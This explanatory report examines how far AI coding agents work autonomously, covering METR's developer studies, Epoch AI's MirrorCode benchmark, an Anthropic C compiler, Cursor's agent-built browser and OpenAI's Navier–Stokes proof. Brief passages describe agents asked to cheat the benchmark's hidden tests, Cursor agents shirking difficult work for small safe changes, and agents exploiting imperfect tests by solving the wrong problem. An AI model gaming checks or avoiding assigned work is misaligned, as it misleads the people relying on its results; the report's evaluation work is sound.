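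*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) examines what happened when a US export control order made Claude Fable 5 unavailable to customers from 12 June to 1 July 2026. It compares how often projects merged changes from Fable 5 users before, during and after the suspension with the rate for developers who never used the model. It also covers eight upgrades within Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet families, comparing each developer's work in the week before and the week after switching.

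The models may have differed in quality even though the title reports no extra output. Developers may give a better model harder work, and a week is a short time to see a change. Review may also limit how much they can merge, whichever model writes the code.

METR had suggested that the gap between passing tests and passing review might be one reason early-2025 AI tools slowed experienced developers down. By February 2026, it had new data suggesting that more recent models speed developers up. The real speedup was probably larger than the data showed, because some developers declined to take part or left some of their work out of the study.

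### Would feedback or better instructions close the gap?

The agents in METR's maintainer study got one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review, so METR doesn't claim that agents can't write code that maintainers would accept. The human changes in the control group were finished versions that projects had already merged. First drafts by people might well do worse than 68%, but METR didn't test any.

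As an invented example, suppose maintainers accept 40% of an agent's changes at first, and the agent fixes half of the rest after reading their comments. Maintainers would then accept 70%, about the same as for the human changes. That could make the agent much more useful, since writing "please add documentation" takes far less time than 26 minutes of repairs. But the extra 30% wouldn't be unassisted successes, because a person would have had to find the faults.

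Clearer instructions can improve an agent's code without any correction during or after the run. The agents in the SWE-bench study were not told to write proper tests, and METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing ones. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* mentions a major upgrade to its scaffold in February 2026, and METR took its solutions from Epoch's runs before that upgrade. The same models might have produced better code with better prompts and scaffolds.

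Instructions don't always prevent these problems, though. In the August study, METR told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to run any style checks the project provided, but three of its four passing solutions still had formatting, style or type errors. FrontierCode's prompts include each project's guidelines for tests and style, but Opus 4.8 still split its multi-line warnings between two methods. A maintainer could add a rule against that particular mistake, but would have to anticipate it first.

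How much this matters depends on what the code is for. Large open-source projects have strict standards because hundreds of people work on them. METR thought tidy code and documentation were unlikely to matter less once agents do the maintenance, since both help as a project grows. For a script that someone will run only once, correct output may be all the user needs, so automatic scoring comes much closer to measuring success.

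## Projects on which agents worked for days

The longest projects that agents have finished without help are ones whose results a program can check. In the best-controlled test, an agent took 14 hours to rebuild a program, a task that would probably take a person at least two weeks. In 2026 AI companies also presented a compiler, a web browser and a mathematical proof that agents had worked on for days. These demonstrations are more spectacular, but people contributed more to them than phrases like "without human intervention" suggest.

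### MirrorCode: rebuilding a program without seeing its code

Epoch AI built its *MirrorCode* benchmark with METR to find the largest software project that AI can complete alone. The benchmark uses 25 existing programs, including Unix utilities, bioinformatics tools and interpreters. The agent has to write a new version of one of them without access to the original's source code or the internet.

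The agent can run the original program any number of times and look at the output. To rebuild a calendar program, for example, it could run the original for February 1900 and see whether the month has 28 or 29 days. The agent also gets the documentation, some example tests and a tool that checks its code against those tests.

Each program has hundreds to thousands of tests, and the new version must print exactly what the original prints in every one. Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests from the agent, so it can't pass by storing a table of correct answers. Epoch AI scores the new version on a separate system that doesn't have the original program, so the agent's code can't call the original. None of the agents that Epoch AI told to cheat succeeded.

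Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI thinks this would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. At the $50 to $100 an hour that METR paid its baseliners, the engineer's work would cost between $4,000 and $68,000. Even two weeks is 80 working hours, and no task in METR's Time Horizon 1.1 takes more than 30 hours.

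The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed on an unusual case in a rarely used command. MirrorCode counts a program as solved only if it passes every test, so these versions don't count, although gotree is MirrorCode's best-known success and most users would probably consider it solved.

### Success by program size

Opus 4.7 had the highest score in June 2026, 56%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. All the models reliably rebuilt small programs such as uuid, which generates identifiers, but none rebuilt a large one. Even failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

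The 56% depends a lot on the mix of program sizes. Ten of the 25 programs are small. If each program counts equally and Opus 4.7 solved all ten every time, they would account for 40 of its 56 percentage points. The other 16 points would come from solving about a quarter of the medium and large programs.

An agent worked for 19 days on one of the largest tasks, at a cost of $2,600. It apparently didn't finish, since no model had solved a large program by then.

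Epoch AI's current leaderboard leaves out the small programs and caps each attempt at seven days and 10 billion tokens, so its scores aren't comparable with those from June. The June scores also predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so they are weak evidence of where agents' limit is now. Epoch AI still describes MirrorCode as not fully solved.

Scores are far lower on a similar benchmark, Mercor's *ProgramBench*, where the best result is 4.3% on 100 tasks. Some of its programs are huge, such as the video software FFmpeg and the database SQLite. Agents on ProgramBench also get only the program and its documentation, while those on MirrorCode can check their work against example tests. Either difference could explain much of the gap in scores.

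### One long project or many short ones?

A reader commenting on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) objected that MirrorCode's programs are mostly collections of standard functions, which an agent can write one at a time. The objection matters because METR doesn't count work as one long task if anyone can trivially split it up.

The objection partly applies to gotree. If the work divided evenly among 40 commands, each would take a person between 2 and 17 hours. But the commands work on the same kind of data, so the agent has to design the shared parts well and avoid breaking old commands when it adds new ones. Rebuilding gotree is therefore harder than doing 40 separate jobs, though probably easier than rebuilding a 16,000-line program in which every part depends on the others.

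The commenter also calls the set-up ideal for a language model, which is fair, since few clients can give a programmer a finished copy of the program they want. *SWE-Journey* (2026), which proposes a test with many rounds of conversation, points out that coding benchmarks typically provide the task upfront, while real users often add and change requirements as they go.

Models may also remember some of the original code, because the programs are open source. Epoch AI screened for memorisation. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of it and failed on some that did, so memory can't explain most of the results, but Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped.

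### Anthropic's C compiler

In early 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6, worked for two weeks and cost just under $20,000, according to Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*.

Carlini required the compiler to work without other software, follow the conventions of the standard compiler GCC and compile the Linux operating system. Carlini also specified parts of the design but left the details to the agents.

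The scaffold was a simple loop. Each agent picked a task, claimed it by writing a small file, did the work, merged it into the shared code and stopped. The loop then started a new session, which had no record of earlier work except the files. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions. Even if all 16 agents had run continuously, the average session would have lasted only about 2 hours 40 minutes.

Carlini describes the agents as working "without active human intervention", and nobody corrected their code line by line. But most of Carlini's effort went into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. During the project, Carlini kept watching for mistakes and writing new tests to catch them. Near the end, the agents kept breaking old features when they added new ones, so Carlini set up automatic checks to prevent this.

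Carlini helped most when the agents first tried to compile Linux. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. His solution was to compile most of the Linux files with GCC and only a random selection with the new compiler. If Linux worked, the new compiler had handled those files correctly, and if it didn't, the agent could switch more of them back to GCC until it found the ones causing the failure. Each agent could then work on a separate, smaller problem.

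Carlini made these changes after the agents had started, so they count as interventions. They were also efficient, since one good test can guide hundreds of sessions. A count of messages to the agents would not include any of them.

The finished compiler had 100,000 lines of code. It could build a working version of Linux for three types of processor, as well as large programs such as SQLite and the game Doom, and it passed 99% of most compiler test suites. But it couldn't compile every project, and the programs it produced ran slower than those GCC produced even with its optimisations turned off. It also needed GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors. Its own assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were unreliable, so Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration.

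Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limits and mostly failed, because new features and fixes often broke something else. On the same project, the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program, and the Opus 4 models before it could barely produce a working compiler.

Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler software LLVM, reviewed the code. *The Claude C Compiler*, by the programmer Simon Willison, quotes him as saying it resembles "a competent textbook implementation" of the kind a strong undergraduate team might build. That is impressive for two weeks of work by agents, although textbooks and existing compilers already contained answers to most of the hard design questions.

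### Cursor's web browser

In January 2026, Cursor, which makes programming tools, gave its agents the less clearly defined goal of building a web browser from scratch. Hundreds of agents worked at the same time for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. They mainly used OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

Cursor's engineers first had to work out how to organise so many agents, and several attempts failed. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a version in which agents claimed tasks in a shared file. Some failed to release their claims, and 20 agents got about as much done as two or three. When Cursor replaced the claims with a looser system, the agents avoided difficult work and made small, safe changes.

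Dividing the roles worked better. Planner agents explored the code and created tasks, worker agents carried them out, and a judge agent decided after each cycle whether to continue. Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the project, says that getting the agents to cooperate and stay focused took extensive experimentation with their prompts. People did this work beforehand, so it is consistent with the claim by Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, that the agents ran for a week without human intervention, but it means that the published run came after several failures.

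Truell said that the browser "kind of works". In *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026), a Cursor engineer said that he wouldn't delete Chrome for it. Willison tried the browser and reported that the Google homepage looked mostly right, but that the buttons had no styling and a huge plus sign floated near one of them (reprinted in Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, 2026).

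Cursor didn't give a cost in dollars but said the agents had used trillions of tokens. One trillion tokens is nearly 500 times as many as the C compiler project used, and would cost more than $9 million at the same average price per token. Cursor used different models, though, and may have paid much less.

A week later, a programmer built another browser with a single agent in three days, as Willison (2026) reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*. It had 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1.6 million for Cursor's. It could also display web pages, and Willison found it very impressive. The programmer steered the agent, so the work was not autonomous, but it shows that neither the number of agents nor the amount of code is a good measure of how large a task they have completed.

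### The Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved a math problem that had been open for about 90 years. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* explains that OpenAI's proof shows it can, in three dimensions and when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The proof doesn't cover fluids with no outside force acting on them.

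OpenAI chose the goal after hearing rumours on 1 September that two of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous list of mathematics problems from 2000, had been solved. It set an unreleased model to work on all the open problems on the list and a few others. About 10,000 agents found the Navier–Stokes proof in 88 hours. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI's executives said the cost was in the "millions of dollars".

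MENA Startup Digest's *OpenAI Says AI System Solved Navier-Stokes Problem After 88 Hours* reports that the agents tried different approaches, shared their findings and used Codex to combine promising ideas. GPT-6 Astra then spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The check came after the agents had found the proof, so it confirmed the result but didn't guide the whole search the way tests guided work on the compiler.

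The agents spent over half their output on problems other than Navier–Stokes, the one that made the headlines. Willison quotes OpenAI figures showing that they wrote about 300 billion tokens in total, 130 billion of them on Navier–Stokes. Many of their approaches to that problem probably led nowhere, but a proof needs only one that works.

According to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians at OpenAI directed the agents. The proof can't count as an unassisted success without a record of what those mathematicians told the agents.

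Some of the ideas also came from people outside OpenAI. Scientific American reports that the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already seen a possible way to make the equations break down. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge followed their approach with the help of Anthropic's models and in August proved a similar result for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of this unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen it. If a person did suggest the approach, the agents had much less to search, but they still had to find a proof that no human had found.

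The proof has no task length in METR's sense, because no person had ever found a proof. The ninety years that the question was open can't be used instead, because they don't show how many hours anyone worked on it.

### Why these projects can overstate autonomy

Companies choose which projects to publish. If they try 100 ambitious projects and agents have a 5% chance of completing each one, about five will succeed. Readers who hear only about those might conclude that agents can usually do such work. Carlini and Lin both describe failures along the way, which makes their accounts more useful, but neither gives a success rate. MirrorCode avoids this problem because Epoch AI chose the programs in advance and counts the failures.

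People also prepare the environment, which can be much of the difficulty. Programmers had spent years writing the compiler tests that Carlini collected, and GCC could give the right answer for any piece of C code. A team creating a new kind of programming language would have neither. It would first have to decide what the language should do and then write the tests, and it might change its mind several times once people tried to use the language.

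Splitting work among agents makes long projects look even longer. OpenAI's 10,000 agents worked for up to 880,000 hours in total, or about 100 years, but none worked for more than 88 hours.

Goldman's article treats the week that Cursor's agents ran as the next step after models that could stay on task for minutes and then hours. The figures for these projects show how misleading it is to use run time in this way:

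| Project | Agents | Run time | Time people would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| gotree (MirrorCode) | 1 | 14 hours | 2 to 17 weeks, by Epoch AI's estimate |
| One of MirrorCode's largest tasks | 1 | 19 days | Weeks to months, but apparently not solved |
| C compiler | 16 | 2 weeks | No estimate |
| Web browser | Hundreds | Close to a week | Months for a team, but the product only partly works |
| Navier–Stokes proof | About 10,000 | 88 hours | Unknown |

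The shortest run produced the clearest evidence of a long task, and the longest run apparently failed. A run takes longer when the agent is slow and makes many mistakes, so a long run can even be a sign of poor performance.

### How automatic checking makes long projects possible

The main finding from MirrorCode holds despite these objections. The agent that rebuilt gotree had no human help during the run, and its work would probably take a person weeks. The compiler also supports this finding, because Carlini's testing could not by itself have produced 100,000 lines of mostly working code. Models that can complete only short tasks couldn't have done either project, even if the work came in pieces.

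METR's time horizon for Opus 4.6 was probably only 5 to 12 hours, but these projects suit agents unusually well. They fit Cotra's view that agents can already do more than 100 hours of work when the instructions are extremely precise.

Checking keeps mistakes from building up over a long project, and it can add little work. Suppose a project has 1,000 steps and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time. If a test catches every mistake and the agent can try again, the agent will finish in about 1,110 attempts, 11% more than if it had made no mistakes.

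The test has to be very good, though. If it misses 1% of about 100 mistakes, about one will slip through on average, and the chance of a flawless result falls to about a third. Carlini found the same in practice and writes that the test must be "nearly perfect", because otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem.

Checks also let agents work in many short sessions. A new agent that knows nothing about the project can run the tests, see what fails and continue from there. This partly replaces the memory a person would bring to a months-long project.

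The projects with better checks generally produced better results. Lean can verify every step of a proof, and the Navier–Stokes proof is correct. The compiler's tests mostly covered whether programs worked, and its main weaknesses include slow output and mediocre code. Another AI agent judged whether work on the browser should continue, and the browser was the least finished of the three. Browser developers do have large public test suites, which Willison had called the "cheat code" for building a browser with AI. The pattern is only suggestive, because the projects also differed in difficulty and used different models.

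Much ordinary software work can be checked automatically. A company that wants to move an old program to a new language can run both versions on the same input and compare the results, as MirrorCode does. Lattner thinks this kind of rewriting is becoming a job for AI. In one of Cursor's other experiments, a long-running agent made the company's video rendering 25 times faster, and Cursor merged the code. In another, agents spent over three weeks moving Cursor's own product to a different web framework. The new version passed its automatic tests, but Lin said it still needed careful review.

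Work that depends on judgement rarely comes with such a checker, and when Hong tested models on everyday tasks, none met Epoch AI's standard for its employees. Someone who wants agents to work alone for days on a new kind of project may have to build the checker first. *SWE-Journey* notes that even making long coding tasks for a benchmark usually takes a lot of expert work. The $251 cost of rebuilding gotree doesn't include that work.
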